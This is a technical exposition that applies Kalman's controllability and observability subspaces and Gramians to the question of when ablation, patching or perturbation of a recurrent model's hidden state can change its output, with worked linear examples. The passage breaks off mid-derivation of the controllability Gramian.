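# Controllability and observability subspaces: which changes to a recurrent model's hidden state can affect its output

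## Hidden states, readouts and interventions

A recurrent model processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Older neural networks for speech and translation work this way. So do some robot controllers, and so does a newer family of language models with state-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known. With $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, $h_t$ for the hidden state and $y_t$ for the output, the model consists of two functions:

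$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(h_t).$$

$F$ updates the state, and $G$ is the readout. In a language model, $x_t$ encodes the current token (a word or part of one), and the final output is a probability for every possible next token.

Earlier inputs can influence later outputs only through the hidden state $h_t$. Control theorists call this the separation property, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) gives it as the reason the state functions as memory. Researchers who want to know how a network remembers something therefore examine its hidden state. For example, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes single units that carry very specific linguistic information. Three of these units form the core of a circuit that makes a verb agree in number with a distant subject.

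Experimenters test what a part of the hidden state does by changing it and watching the output. Often they detect no change in the output. Such a null result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the output could have changed at all. Control theory defines two subspaces that are relevant here. The controllable subspace contains the states that inputs can produce starting from zero, and the unobservable subspace contains the directions along which a perturbation never changes any present or future output.

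### Three recurrent models

The plainest trained network has the update

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}),$$

where training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$, and $\tanh$ squashes each entry to a value between −1 and 1. As Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, point out, a unit of this kind overwrites its content at every step. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, can keep it:

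$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}),$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of each unit's old value is replaced by the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters that candidate. (Some papers and software libraries swap $z_t$ and $1-z_t$.) When an experimenter adds a vector to $h_{t-1}$, a unit keeps nearly all of its change if its update gate is close to 0. It loses most of the change if its update gate is close to 1 and its reset gate is close to 0, although the change can still affect the gates.

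An earlier version of the GRU computes $r_t \odot (U h_{t-1})$ instead. Chung and colleagues found that the two versions performed equally well, but the difference matters when editing the state. Closing a unit's reset gate in the equations above keeps that unit's content out of every candidate, whereas in the earlier version it keeps all units' content out of that unit's candidate only. An older, related architecture, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), carries a memory cell $c_t$ as well as the activation $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, where $o_t$ is an output gate. Its hidden state in the general equation is therefore the pair of memory cell and activation.

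A linear state-space layer drops the nonlinearity from the update:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

$A$ carries the state forward, $B$ writes the input into it, and $C$ reads the output from it. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) also adds a term $D x_t$ to the output. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) treats this term as a skip connection and leaves it out of the exposition. It can be omitted here too, because it bypasses the hidden state, so no change to $h_t$ can affect the output through it.

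In a model with many layers, "output" can mean one layer's output or the whole model's. In the layer of Smith and colleagues, a nonlinear function turns $y_t$ into the layer's output, which feeds the next layer. The model's output comes only after the last layer. A change to one layer's hidden state cannot affect the model's output if it leaves all of that layer's present and future outputs unchanged. Even if the change does alter those outputs, later layers may discard the difference, leaving the model's output the same.

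### Perturbation, ablation and patching

A perturbation adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, perturbed RWKV-v5, a 7-billion-parameter recurrent language model. They contrasted the model's hidden states on the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", scaled the resulting vector by 0.5, and added it to the state at the last token before the model's reply. When asked in English for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French.

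Ablation removes a unit, a direction or a subspace from the state by setting it to zero or to its mean. In 21 episodes, *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) set the controller's entire hidden state to zero before every step. This removed both the memory and the interaction between units within the step, so the result cannot be attributed to memory alone. Zero is also an arbitrary value that a unit may never take in normal operation. Setting a component to its mean keeps the model closer to its usual states. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, it also deletes the information that varies across inputs while preserving what is constant.

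Patching replaces part of the hidden state with its value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt ("The Louvre is in") and saves the activations, then runs it on a destination prompt ("The Colosseum is in") with some activations overwritten by the saved ones, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Patching has an advantage over ablation because the two prompts share almost everything except the landmark, so the patch tests for the landmark and little else.

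Choosing which component to patch requires a guess about how the network stores information, and that guess can be badly wrong. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), GRUs of size 64 had to memorize and repeat token sequences. Interventions designed around pairs of adjacent tokens succeeded 1% of the time, while interventions designed for an "onion" code, which the network peels layer by layer as it generates, succeeded 87% of the time on the same networks. The choice of replacement value, output metric and reference distribution also matters, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave these choices implicit.

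All these interventions have one form. Each turns $h$ into $h + \delta$, and they differ in where $\delta$ comes from. For a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, and with $\mu$ for the mean hidden state:

| Intervention | Vector added to the state |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | $\delta$ = any vector the experimenter picks |
| Ablation to zero | $\delta = -(v^\top h)\,v$ |
| Ablation to the mean | $\delta = -\big(v^\top (h-\mu)\big)\,v$ |
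| Patching | $\delta = \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h\big)\,v$ |

If the experimenter patches the whole state, $\delta$ is the difference between the two runs' hidden states, which is how *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) writes it. The experimenter sets the size of $\delta$ only in a perturbation. In the other cases, it depends on what the state contained.

### Jacobians, eigenvectors and covariance

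The Jacobian of a function is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th component of the function's result changes with the $j$-th component of its argument. The update $F$ has one Jacobian with respect to the previous state and another with respect to the input. In the tanh network, the state Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(1-h_t^2)\,U$, so a unit saturated near 1 or −1 hardly responds to small changes in the previous state. In the linear layer, the state Jacobian is $A$ at every step. A perturbation $\delta$ to the state changes the state $k$ steps later by approximately the product of the $k$ intervening state Jacobians times $\delta$. In the linear layer, this change is exactly $A^k \delta$, and the output changes by $C A^k \delta$.

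A perturbation can affect the current output directly, or affect later outputs by entering later states. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) separated these two routes in Mamba models when averaging Jacobians over a thousand text passages. One of their matrices includes only the path through the layer's output at the current position, and the other also includes the paths through that layer's future states.

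Eigenvectors make repeated multiplication by one matrix tractable. A right eigenvector $r$ of a matrix $J$ satisfies $Jr = \lambda r$, a left eigenvector $\ell$ satisfies $\ell^\top J = \lambda \ell^\top$, and the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $J$ has a full set of them, scaled so that $\ell_a^\top r_a = 1$, then

$$J^k \delta = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \,(\ell_a^\top \delta).$$

The left eigenvector measures how much of the perturbation enters a mode, the right eigenvector gives the direction in which the mode appears in the state, and $|\lambda_a|$ sets how fast it fades. In a symmetric matrix left and right eigenvectors coincide, but recurrent matrices are rarely symmetric. Take two units with

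$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The slow mode, with eigenvalue 0.9, has right eigenvector $(1, 0)$ and left eigenvector $(1, 2.5)$. It involves only the first unit's activity, but a push on the second unit excites it 2.5 times as strongly as an equal push on the first. Ten steps after a push of size 1 on the second unit, only 0.001 of the push remains in that unit, while the first unit differs by 0.87 from its unperturbed value.

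In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this analysis to trained networks, including an LSTM that classified Yelp reviews. They computed Jacobians at approximate fixed points, which are states that the update barely changes when the input is zero. They then converted each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into a time constant $|1/\log|\lambda||$, measured in tokens. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Since the average review has about 175 words, few modes could retain anything from its beginning.

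The covariance of hidden states, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top]$, describes how the state varies over a body of inputs. The variance along $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$, which is also the average squared size of $\delta$ when an experimenter ablates $v$ to its mean. Patching between two independent runs doubles this average. In the Yelp network, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, so a mean ablation along most of the others would barely move the state. *GHOST* (2026), a method for shrinking Mamba-2 models, uses the covariance to measure how far the inputs drive each state direction, and separately measures how strongly the output depends on that direction.

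### When the output cannot change

The form $h + \delta$ suggests two reasons an intervention might not change the output, both of which are worth checking before running it. The component to be removed may already be absent from $h$, so that $\delta = 0$. Or $\delta$ may be large, but no later computation depends on it.

The two-unit system above can show either. Suppose the input enters only the first unit, and the output is that unit's value. Starting from zero, the second unit stays at zero, so ablating or patching it has no effect, but perturbing it changes the output from the next step on. Now suppose the input enters only the second unit, and the output is the second unit's value. With independent random inputs of variance 1, the first unit's variance settles at about 18.5, against 1.3 for the second. The first unit then holds 93% of the variance in the state, but no intervention on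 it can alter the output, so an experimenter who looked only at the covariance would pick the wrong unit.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes causally disconnected subspaces from dormant ones, though it studies transformers, where the relevant hidden activations do not recur. A subspace is causally disconnected if changing its value never affects the model's output. It is dormant if patching in values that occur on real inputs has almost no effect, but some other value would change the output substantially. The paper's toy network has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output.

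Patching along mixed directions can give misleading results. When the toy network runs on $x = 3$, patching either the first or the second unit from a run on $x = 5$ leaves the output at 3. Patching along the diagonal between them gives the state $(4, 1, 3)$ and the output 5, the same output as patching the unit that carries the signal. This happens because the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, differs between the runs, and the patch carries part of that difference into the second unit, which is normally dormant but can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, in a layer with 3,072 hidden activations that the rest of the model reads only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are unread. Patching one direction in that layer cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching only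 the unread part of that direction had no effect, patching only the remainder cut the preference by 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Two components that each have little effect alone can therefore have a considerable effect together, and testing directions one at a time can understate or overstate their importance.

Recurrent networks trained to act also seem to have parts of the state that do not matter for a given task. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), a single preprint, reports that a navigating agent normally needed about 250 steps to settle on its solution, but only about 50 when it started with a well-adapted hidden state. Randomizing the dimensions that a correlation analysis had ranked highest brought the number of steps back to 250. The preprint calls the low-ranked dimensions causally irrelevant, but that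 conclusion covers only this task and this measure of success, and may not hold for other outputs.

Recovering information from a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. On Mamba-2, Wang and Reid could recover the intermediate concept in a chain of reasoning better from the recurrent state than from the residual stream (the vector that passes from layer to layer at one token position) on all six of their task families. Yet one of their edits to the recurrent state redirected the model's final answer in only 1 of 90 two-step questions. A failed edit is not conclusive either. When they exchanged the coordinates of two concepts in both the state and the residual stream, the target word entered the model's top five predictions in 114 of 335 trials. With an edit that always pushed towards the target, it did so in 333. The two edits differed in size as well as construction, so the comparison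 does not show which method is better, but it does show that the model could read those directions. These results come from one preprint.

In a nonlinear model, whether changing a direction in the hidden state has any effect can also depend on the rest of the state. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If a component fires when either of two others is on, switching one of them off changes nothing as long as the other stays on, even though the component reads both. In a linear layer, changing the state by $\delta$ changes the output $k$ steps later by $C A^k \delta$, whatever else the state contains and whatever inputs follow. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ therefore determine, before any run, which state components the inputs can produce and which ones can affect the output. Rudolf Kalman worked out how between 1960 and 1963.

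## Kalman's subspaces and the four-part decomposition, 1960 to 1963

Control engineers in the 1950s described a linear system either with a transfer function, which relates the inputs to the outputs and leaves out the state, or with state equations, like those of the linear layer, which include it. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the two descriptions are not interchangeable, though engineers often treated them as if they were. The relation between inputs and outputs determines only one part of a system, and the state may have other parts that no one could detect from any record of inputs and outputs.

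The result grew out of the practical problem of bringing a machine to a target state in the least possible time. Kalman (1968) recounts in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* that by 1957 he had reduced the discrete-time version to writing the state as a combination of a certain sequence of vectors. He presented the general theory in Mexico City in September 1959 and in Moscow in June 1960. In 1957, R. V. Gamkrelidze, who worked on optimal control in the Soviet Union, had published the same algebraic condition for systems with one input, but he treated it as a technical assumption for one kind of problem rather than as a property of the system.

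Kalman's 1963 paper treats continuous time. The versions below are for the discrete-time layer $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, $y_t = C h_t$, whose state $h_t$ has $n$ components. "Output" means this layer's output $y_t$ until the report introduces a second layer.

### The two subspaces and their rank tests

If the layer starts from $h_0 = 0$, applying the update $t$ times gives

$$h_t = Bx_t + ABx_{t-1} + \dots + A^{t-1}Bx_1.$$

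With a free choice of inputs, the states that can occur at step $t$ are exactly the combinations of the columns of $B, AB, \dots, A^{t-1}B$. The controllable subspace collects them for all $t$:

$$\mathcal R = \operatorname{span}(B, AB, A^2B, \dots).$$

A language model's states all lie in $\mathcal R$, but they fill only a small part of it because the model's inputs come from a finite vocabulary.

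The list of blocks is infinite, but the first $n$ are enough. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every $n \times n$ matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, so for some numbers $c_0, \dots, c_{n-1}$

$$A^n = c_0 I + c_1 A + \dots + c_{n-1}A^{n-1}.$$

By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, $A^n$ is a linear combination of $I, A, \dots, A^{n-1}$. Therefore $A^nB$ is a combination of the earlier blocks $B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B$ and adds nothing to their span. Repeatedly multiplying by $A$ shows the same for every later block. The dimension of the reachable subspace $\mathcal R$ is therefore the rank of $[B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$. If the rank is $n$, inputs can produce every state.

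In his 1968 lectures, Kalman calls a state reachable if inputs can produce it from zero, and controllable if inputs can bring it to zero. The two properties can differ in discrete time. If $A$ and $B$ are zero, every state becomes zero after one step, so every state is controllable in this sense, but only the zero state is reachable. The properties coincide whenever $A$ is invertible. In this report, "controllable" always means "reachable".

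A perturbation $\delta$ changes the linear layer's output $k$ steps later by $CA^k\delta$, whatever inputs follow, because those inputs add the same terms to the perturbed and the unperturbed run. The perturbations that never change any output therefore form the unobservable subspace

$$\mathcal N = \{\delta : CA^k\delta = 0 \text{ for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots\}.$$

This is the common kernel of $C, CA, CA^2, \dots$, where the kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero. Cayley–Hamilton shortens this list too. If $C\delta, CA\delta, \dots, CA^{n-1}\delta$ are all zero, then

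$$CA^n\delta = c_0C\delta + c_1CA\delta + \dots + c_{n-1}CA^{n-1}\delta = 0,$$

and likewise for every higher power. Stacking $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ on top of each other gives the observability matrix, and the dimension of $\mathcal N$ is $n$ minus its rank.

If a perturbation at step $t$ changes none of the $n$ outputs $y_t, \dots, y_{t+n-1}$, it will therefore never change any output, and an experimenter can stop checking. Some systems require checking all $n$ outputs. In a chain of $n$ units where each unit passes its value to the next and the output is the last unit's value, a perturbation to the first unit reaches the output only after $n-1$ steps. The argument uses powers of one fixed matrix, so it does not directly apply to nonlinear networks.

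### Splitting the state into four parts

Multiplication by $A$ maps each of the two subspaces into itself. In $\mathcal R$ it turns each block $A^kB$ into the next one. In $\mathcal N$, if $CA^k\delta = 0$ for every $k$, then $CA^k(A\delta) = CA^{k+1}\delta = 0$ for every $k$ as well. The intersection $\mathcal R \cap \mathcal N$ and the sum $\mathcal R + \mathcal N$ inherit this property. Lall, in *Kalman canonical form*, a Stanford lecture, uses these subspaces to build a basis for the state space in four steps:

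1. Choose a basis $T_1$ of $\mathcal R \cap \mathcal N$. These directions are controllable but unobservable.
2. Add vectors $T_2$ that extend $T_1$ to a basis of $\mathcal R$. They supply the controllable and observable part.
3. Add vectors $T_3$ that extend $T_1$ to a basis of $\mathcal N$. They supply the part that is neither controllable nor observable.
4. Add vectors $T_4$ that complete a basis of the whole state space. They supply the uncontrollable but observable part.

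The vectors in $T_3$ are linearly independent of those in $T_1$ and $T_2$. Any combination of the vectors in $T_1$ and $T_2$ lies in $\mathcal R$, so if it also lies in $\mathcal N$, it belongs to the intersection $\mathcal R \cap \mathcal N$, which $T_1$ already spans.

Now write $h = Tz$ with $T = [T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4]$. In the coordinates $z$ the three matrices become

$$T^{-1}AT = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & A_{12} & A_{13} & A_{14} \\ 0 & A_{22} & 0 & A_{24} \\ 0 & 0 & A_{33} & A_{34} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & A_{44} \end{pmatrix}, \quad T^{-1}B = \begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad CT = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & C_2 & 0 & C_4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

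Every zero follows from the two subspaces. $A$ keeps $T_1$ and $T_2$ inside $\mathcal R$, so the first two columns are zero in the last two rows. $A$ also keeps $T_1$ and $T_3$ inside $\mathcal N$, so the first and third columns are zero in the second and fourth rows. The columns of $B$ lie in $\mathcal R$, and $C$ sends everything in $\mathcal N$ to zero.

The output depends only on $z_2$ and $z_4$. Because $z_4$ depends only on its own past, it stays at zero if it starts there, and $z_2$ then depends only on its own past and the input. When the state starts at zero, the controllable and observable part, $z_2$, therefore produces the entire output. The other three parts could be removed or given different matrices without changing the output for any input sequence. Conversely, Kalman proved that the input-output relation determines the controllable and observable part up to a change of coordinates.

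The system determines $\mathcal R$, $\mathcal N$, their intersection and their sum, and therefore the dimension of each part, but steps 2 to 4 allow many choices of $T_2$, $T_3$ and $T_4$. Kalman showed this by writing a four-dimensional system in two sets of coordinates. The uncontrollable but observable part drives both unobservable parts in one set of coordinates and neither in the other. Both forms are correct, so a diagram of which part drives which can depend on the choice of basis.

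The states outside $\mathcal R$ do not form an "uncontrollable subspace", because two of them can add up to a state inside $\mathcal R$. In the 1968 lectures, Kalman therefore calls it an abuse of language to use "unreachable state" for a vector in a chosen complement of $\mathcal R$. An experimenter can take the directions perpendicular to $\mathcal R$ as the complement, but Kalman regards that choice as a convenient convention with no justification in the system itself. Likewise, the states outside $\mathcal N$ do not form an "observable subspace", and the choice of complement is again a convention. Adding any vector from $\mathcal N$ to a perturbation leaves its effect on the output unchanged, so a perturbation that lies almost entirely in $\mathcal N$ can still affect the output through the small remainder.

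Unobservable parts can still cause trouble in a physical or numerical system. Kalman describes an analog computer with an unstable unobservable part. Noise excites that part, which grows without affecting the output until the machine leaves its linear range and stops working. In digital arithmetic, an unobservable mode with eigenvalue 1.1 that starts at 1 exceeds the largest single-precision number after about 930 steps. The computer then stores it as infinity, and multiplying infinity by the zero in $C$ gives an undefined output.

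### One mode in each part

*Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) gives a simpler test for when the eigenvalues of $A$ are all different. The test uses coordinates in which $A$ is diagonal, so that each coordinate is one mode. A mode with left eigenvector $\ell_a$ and right eigenvector $r_a$ is uncontrollable if its row of the transformed input matrix is zero ($\ell_a^\top B = 0$), and unobservable if its column of the transformed output matrix is zero ($Cr_a = 0$).

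A system with four modes can have one in each part:

$$A = \operatorname{diag}(0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.7,\ 0.6), \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input enters modes 1 and 2, and the output is the sum of modes 1 and 3. The rank tests agree with Gilbert's. The vectors $B = (1,1,0,0)$ and $AB = (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0)$ are not parallel, so they span modes 1 and 2. Modes 2 and 4 span the common kernel of the rows $C$ and $CA = (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0)$.

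The eigenvalues must differ here. If modes 1 and 2 both had eigenvalue 0.9, $AB$ would be a multiple of $B$, and two modes that started at zero would always have the same value. Gilbert describes this case as two identical systems with one input. The input can move either system to any value, but it cannot affect the difference between them.

Let $m_i$ be the value of mode $i$ when the experimenter intervenes, and suppose that all runs start from zero. The output $k$ steps later then changes as follows:

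| Mode | Part | Ablation to zero | Patching from another run | Adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | controllable, observable | $-0.9^k\, m_1$ | $0.9^k\,(m_1^{\text{source}} - m_1)$ | $0.9^k$ |
| 2 | controllable, unobservable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | uncontrollable, observable | 0, because $m_3$ is already 0 | 0, because $m_3$ is 0 in both runs | $0.7^k$ |
| 4 | uncontrollable, unobservable | 0, because $m_4$ is already 0 | 0, because $m_4$ is 0 in both runs | 0 |

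Ablation and patching give null results for modes 2, 3 and 4, so the output from these tests does not distinguish them. The value of $\delta$ under ablation separates mode 2, where it is $-m_2$, from modes 3 and 4, where it is zero. Adding a vector separates mode 3 from mode 4, but it puts the layer in a state that no input could have produced. The resulting $0.7^k$ therefore describes how the output would respond to mode 3, but this response does not occur in an ordinary run.

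These entries change if the layer has a bias, a constant vector $b$ added at every step. Suppose the bias adds 0.3 to mode 3. Inputs still cannot affect that mode, but its value now settles at $0.3/(1-0.7) = 1$. Ablating it to zero then lowers the output by 1 at once and by $0.7^k$ after $k$ steps, because the bias gradually restores it. Patching between runs at the same step still has no effect, because the bias has brought mode 3 to the same value in both. Ablating the mode to its mean also has no effect once it has settled. Patching from step 1 of one run into step 10 of another does have an effect, because $m_3$ is 0.3 at step 1 and 0.97 at step 10.

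A nonzero initial state has a similar effect, but a temporary one. If mode 3 starts at 1 and there is no bias, its value after ten steps is $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$, so ablation at that point changes the output by only 0.03. Patching detects mode 3 only if the two runs started differently. If every run starts from the same learned initial state, patching at matching steps gives a null result however strongly the output depends on the mode. In general, with a bias and an initial state $h_0$,

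$$h_t = A^th_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}A^kb + (\text{a vector in } \mathcal R).$$

The first two terms are the same in every run from the same start, so they cancel when the experimenter subtracts one run from another. So $\delta$ always lies in $\mathcal R$ if the experimenter patches the whole state at the same step. Ablation to zero also removes the common terms, so it can change parts of the state that inputs never reach.

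### When every unit carries every mode

In the four-mode example, each unit of the layer holds exactly one mode, but the coordinates of physical systems and trained networks need not separate the modes this way. Kalman illustrates this with an electrical network that contains an inductor and a capacitor, matched to a resistance of 1. The applied voltage drives both the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor, and the current depends on both. However, the sum of flux and charge is unobservable, and their difference is uncontrollable. From rest, the network therefore behaves exactly like a resistor. Adding equal amounts to flux and charge never changes the current, but adding to only one of them does.

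The four modes can be mixed in a similar way. Let the units' values be $g = Qm$, where $Q$ is a 4×4 Hadamard matrix (a matrix of entries 1 and −1 with perpendicular rows) divided by 2:

$$Q = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is its own inverse. The layer still computes the same outputs from the same inputs, but its matrices are now

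$$QAQ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.05 & 0.1 & 0\\ 0.05 & 0.75 & 0 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.75 & 0.05\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.05 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad QB = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad CQ = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding 1 to unit 1 adds ½ to every mode and changes the output after $k$ steps by $0.5(0.9^k + 0.7^k)$. Unit 2 gives the same response. For units 3 and 4 the response is $0.5(0.9^k - 0.7^k)$, which is zero at first, rises to 0.21 after five steps and then fades. An experimenter who tests one unit at a time and waits at least one step will correctly conclude that every unit can affect the output, even though half of the state space is unobservable. Raising unit 1 and lowering unit 2 by the same amount never changes the output, and the same is true of units 3 and 4.

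The information is nevertheless present in the single-unit tests, provided the experimenter keeps the full time courses. Placed side by side as columns, the four responses form the observability matrix:

| Steps after the perturbation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

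The first two columns are equal, and so are the last two, which gives the two unobservable directions. Scoring each unit only as "effect" or "no effect" discards these equalities. The calculation also depends on linearity, because it assumes that the effect of a joint perturbation is the sum of the separate effects.

Ablating a single unit creates a different problem. When the layer starts from zero, its state stays in $\mathcal R$, where unit 1 equals unit 3 and unit 2 equals unit 4. Setting only unit 1 to zero breaks the first equality and takes the state out of $\mathcal R$. The output changes by $-0.5\,g_1(0.9^k + 0.7^k)$, and the $0.7^k$ term comes from mode 3, which is always zero in ordinary runs. Half of the immediate effect therefore passes through a mode that is normally inactive. Similarly, patching along a mixed direction activated a dormant unit in the toy network of Makelov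 and colleagues. Setting units 1 and 3 to zero together keeps the state in $\mathcal R$ and changes the output by $-0.9^k\, g_1$, with no contribution from mode 3.

Kalman remarked in 1963 that engineers usually cannot identify the redundant components of an analog computer without a change of variables. Lo Iudice, Sorrentino and Garofalo (2019), in *On node controllability and observability in complex dynamical networks*, return to this problem for power grids, traffic networks and other systems in which each state variable belongs to a physical node. Engineers need to know which nodes the inputs can steer and which nodes' states can be reconstructed from sensor readings, but the Kalman decomposition uses new coordinates that do not correspond to nodes.

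Lo Iudice and colleagues prove that the largest set of nodes that inputs can steer to arbitrary values at the same time has as many members as $\mathcal R$ has dimensions, but that the set need not be unique. In the mixed system, it contains one of units 1 and 3 and one of units 2 and 4, so there are four possible sets. The values of the chosen pair then determine those of the other two units. They point out that earlier work mostly relied on a theorem that finds only one of the possible sets.

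For observability, their definition asks whether an observer who knows the inputs and outputs can reconstruct a node's value. The observer can do so exactly when the node's unit vector is perpendicular to $\mathcal N$, and the set of such nodes is unique. No unit of the mixed system qualifies. An observer can recover the sum of units 1 and 2 and the sum of units 3 and 4, but none of the four values separately. (Lo Iudice and colleagues assume that each input and each sensor is attached to one node, which is not so here, but these two criteria do not depend on that assumption.) "Observable unit" could also mean a unit whose perturbation changes the output. This weaker condition requires only that the unit vector lie outside $\mathcal N$, and all four units meet it.

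Unobservable directions can also extend across layers. Gilbert showed that two systems, each fully controllable and observable, can lose either property when one feeds the other. Suppose the first layer computes $p_t = 0.9p_{t-1} + x_t$, the second computes $q_t = 0.5q_{t-1} + p_t$, and the model's output is $0.9p_t - 0.4q_t$. Adding 1 to the first layer's state before the second layer receives it changes the first layer's output by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The model's output changes by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so the first layer's slower decay doesn't appear in it. Adding 4 to $p_t$ and 9 to $q_t$ at the same time never changes the model's output, although neither layer has an unobservable direction on its own.

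These examples all depend on exact zeros or exact cancellations, which small changes to the matrices destroy. If $C$ in the four-mode system were $(1, 0.001, 1, 0)$, mode 2 would count as observable, although adding 1 to it would change the output by at most 0.001. In 1957 Kalman tried to show that controllability is almost always complete, and he later judged the claim correct after a small technical modification. A rank test on a trained layer will therefore often classify every direction as controllable and observable, including directions whose effects are too small to measure. An experimenter needs Gramians to compare the strengths of those effects.

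## Gramians, Hankel singular values and balanced truncation, 1981

A layer with one output has an unobservable direction only if the determinant of its observability matrix is exactly zero. This condition is one polynomial equation in the entries of $A$ and $C$, and the weights that satisfy it take up no volume in the space of all weights, just as a curve takes up no area on a page. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, so it will almost never end on such weights unless something forces it to, such as a pruning method that sets columns of $C$ to zero. The same argument applies to controllability.

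Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, called this problem structural instability, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to a model can change the dimensions of its controllable and unobservable subspaces. It also causes numerical trouble, because a program that computes a rank must decide which small numbers to treat as zero. Moore used a method from statistics to address this. He treated the system's responses to injected signals as data, ranked state directions by the size of those responses, and used the ranking to build "working approximations" of Kalman's subspaces. The information needed to do this is contained in two matrices.

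### The two Gramians

The observability Gramian is

$$W_o = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k.$$

Squaring the output changes $CA^k\delta$ that follow a perturbation $\delta$ and adding them over all steps gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \|CA^k\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top W_o\, \delta.$$

The sum is zero only if every term is zero, so the kernel of $W_o$ is exactly the unobservable subspace $\mathcal N$. For all other directions, $W_o$ gives the size of the effect on the output, while the rank test shows only that there is one. In the four-mode system with a read gain of 0.001 on mode 2, adding 1 to mode 2 produces a summed squared output change of 0.0000028, compared with 5.26 for adding 1 to mode 1. Kao and Hennequin (2019), in *Neuroscience out of control*, point out that the value can be low either because the perturbation decays quickly or because it persists but moves only through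 directions that barely affect the readout.

The diagonal of $W_o$ gives the effect of changing each unit alone, but the effect of changing several units together also depends on the off-diagonal entries. In the mixed version of the four-mode system, adding 1 to either unit 1 or unit 2 gives a summed squared change in the output of 3.16. The off-diagonal entry for these units is also 3.16, so adding 1 to both gives 12.6, while adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other gives zero.

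The controllability Gramian is

$$W_c = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k.$$

It determines how much input a state costs. To bring the layer from zero to a state $h$ in $t$ steps, the inputs must satisfy $h = Ru$, where $R = [B, AB, \dots, A^{t-1}B]$ and $u$ stacks the inputs with the most recent on top. Many choices of $u$ may work. The one with the smallest sum of squares is $u = R^\top (RR^\top)^{-1}h$, and that sum, the input energy, is $h^\top (RR^\top)^{-1}h$. Since $RR^\top$ consists of the first $t$ terms of $W_c$, the least energy falls towards

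$$h^\top W_c^{-1} h$$

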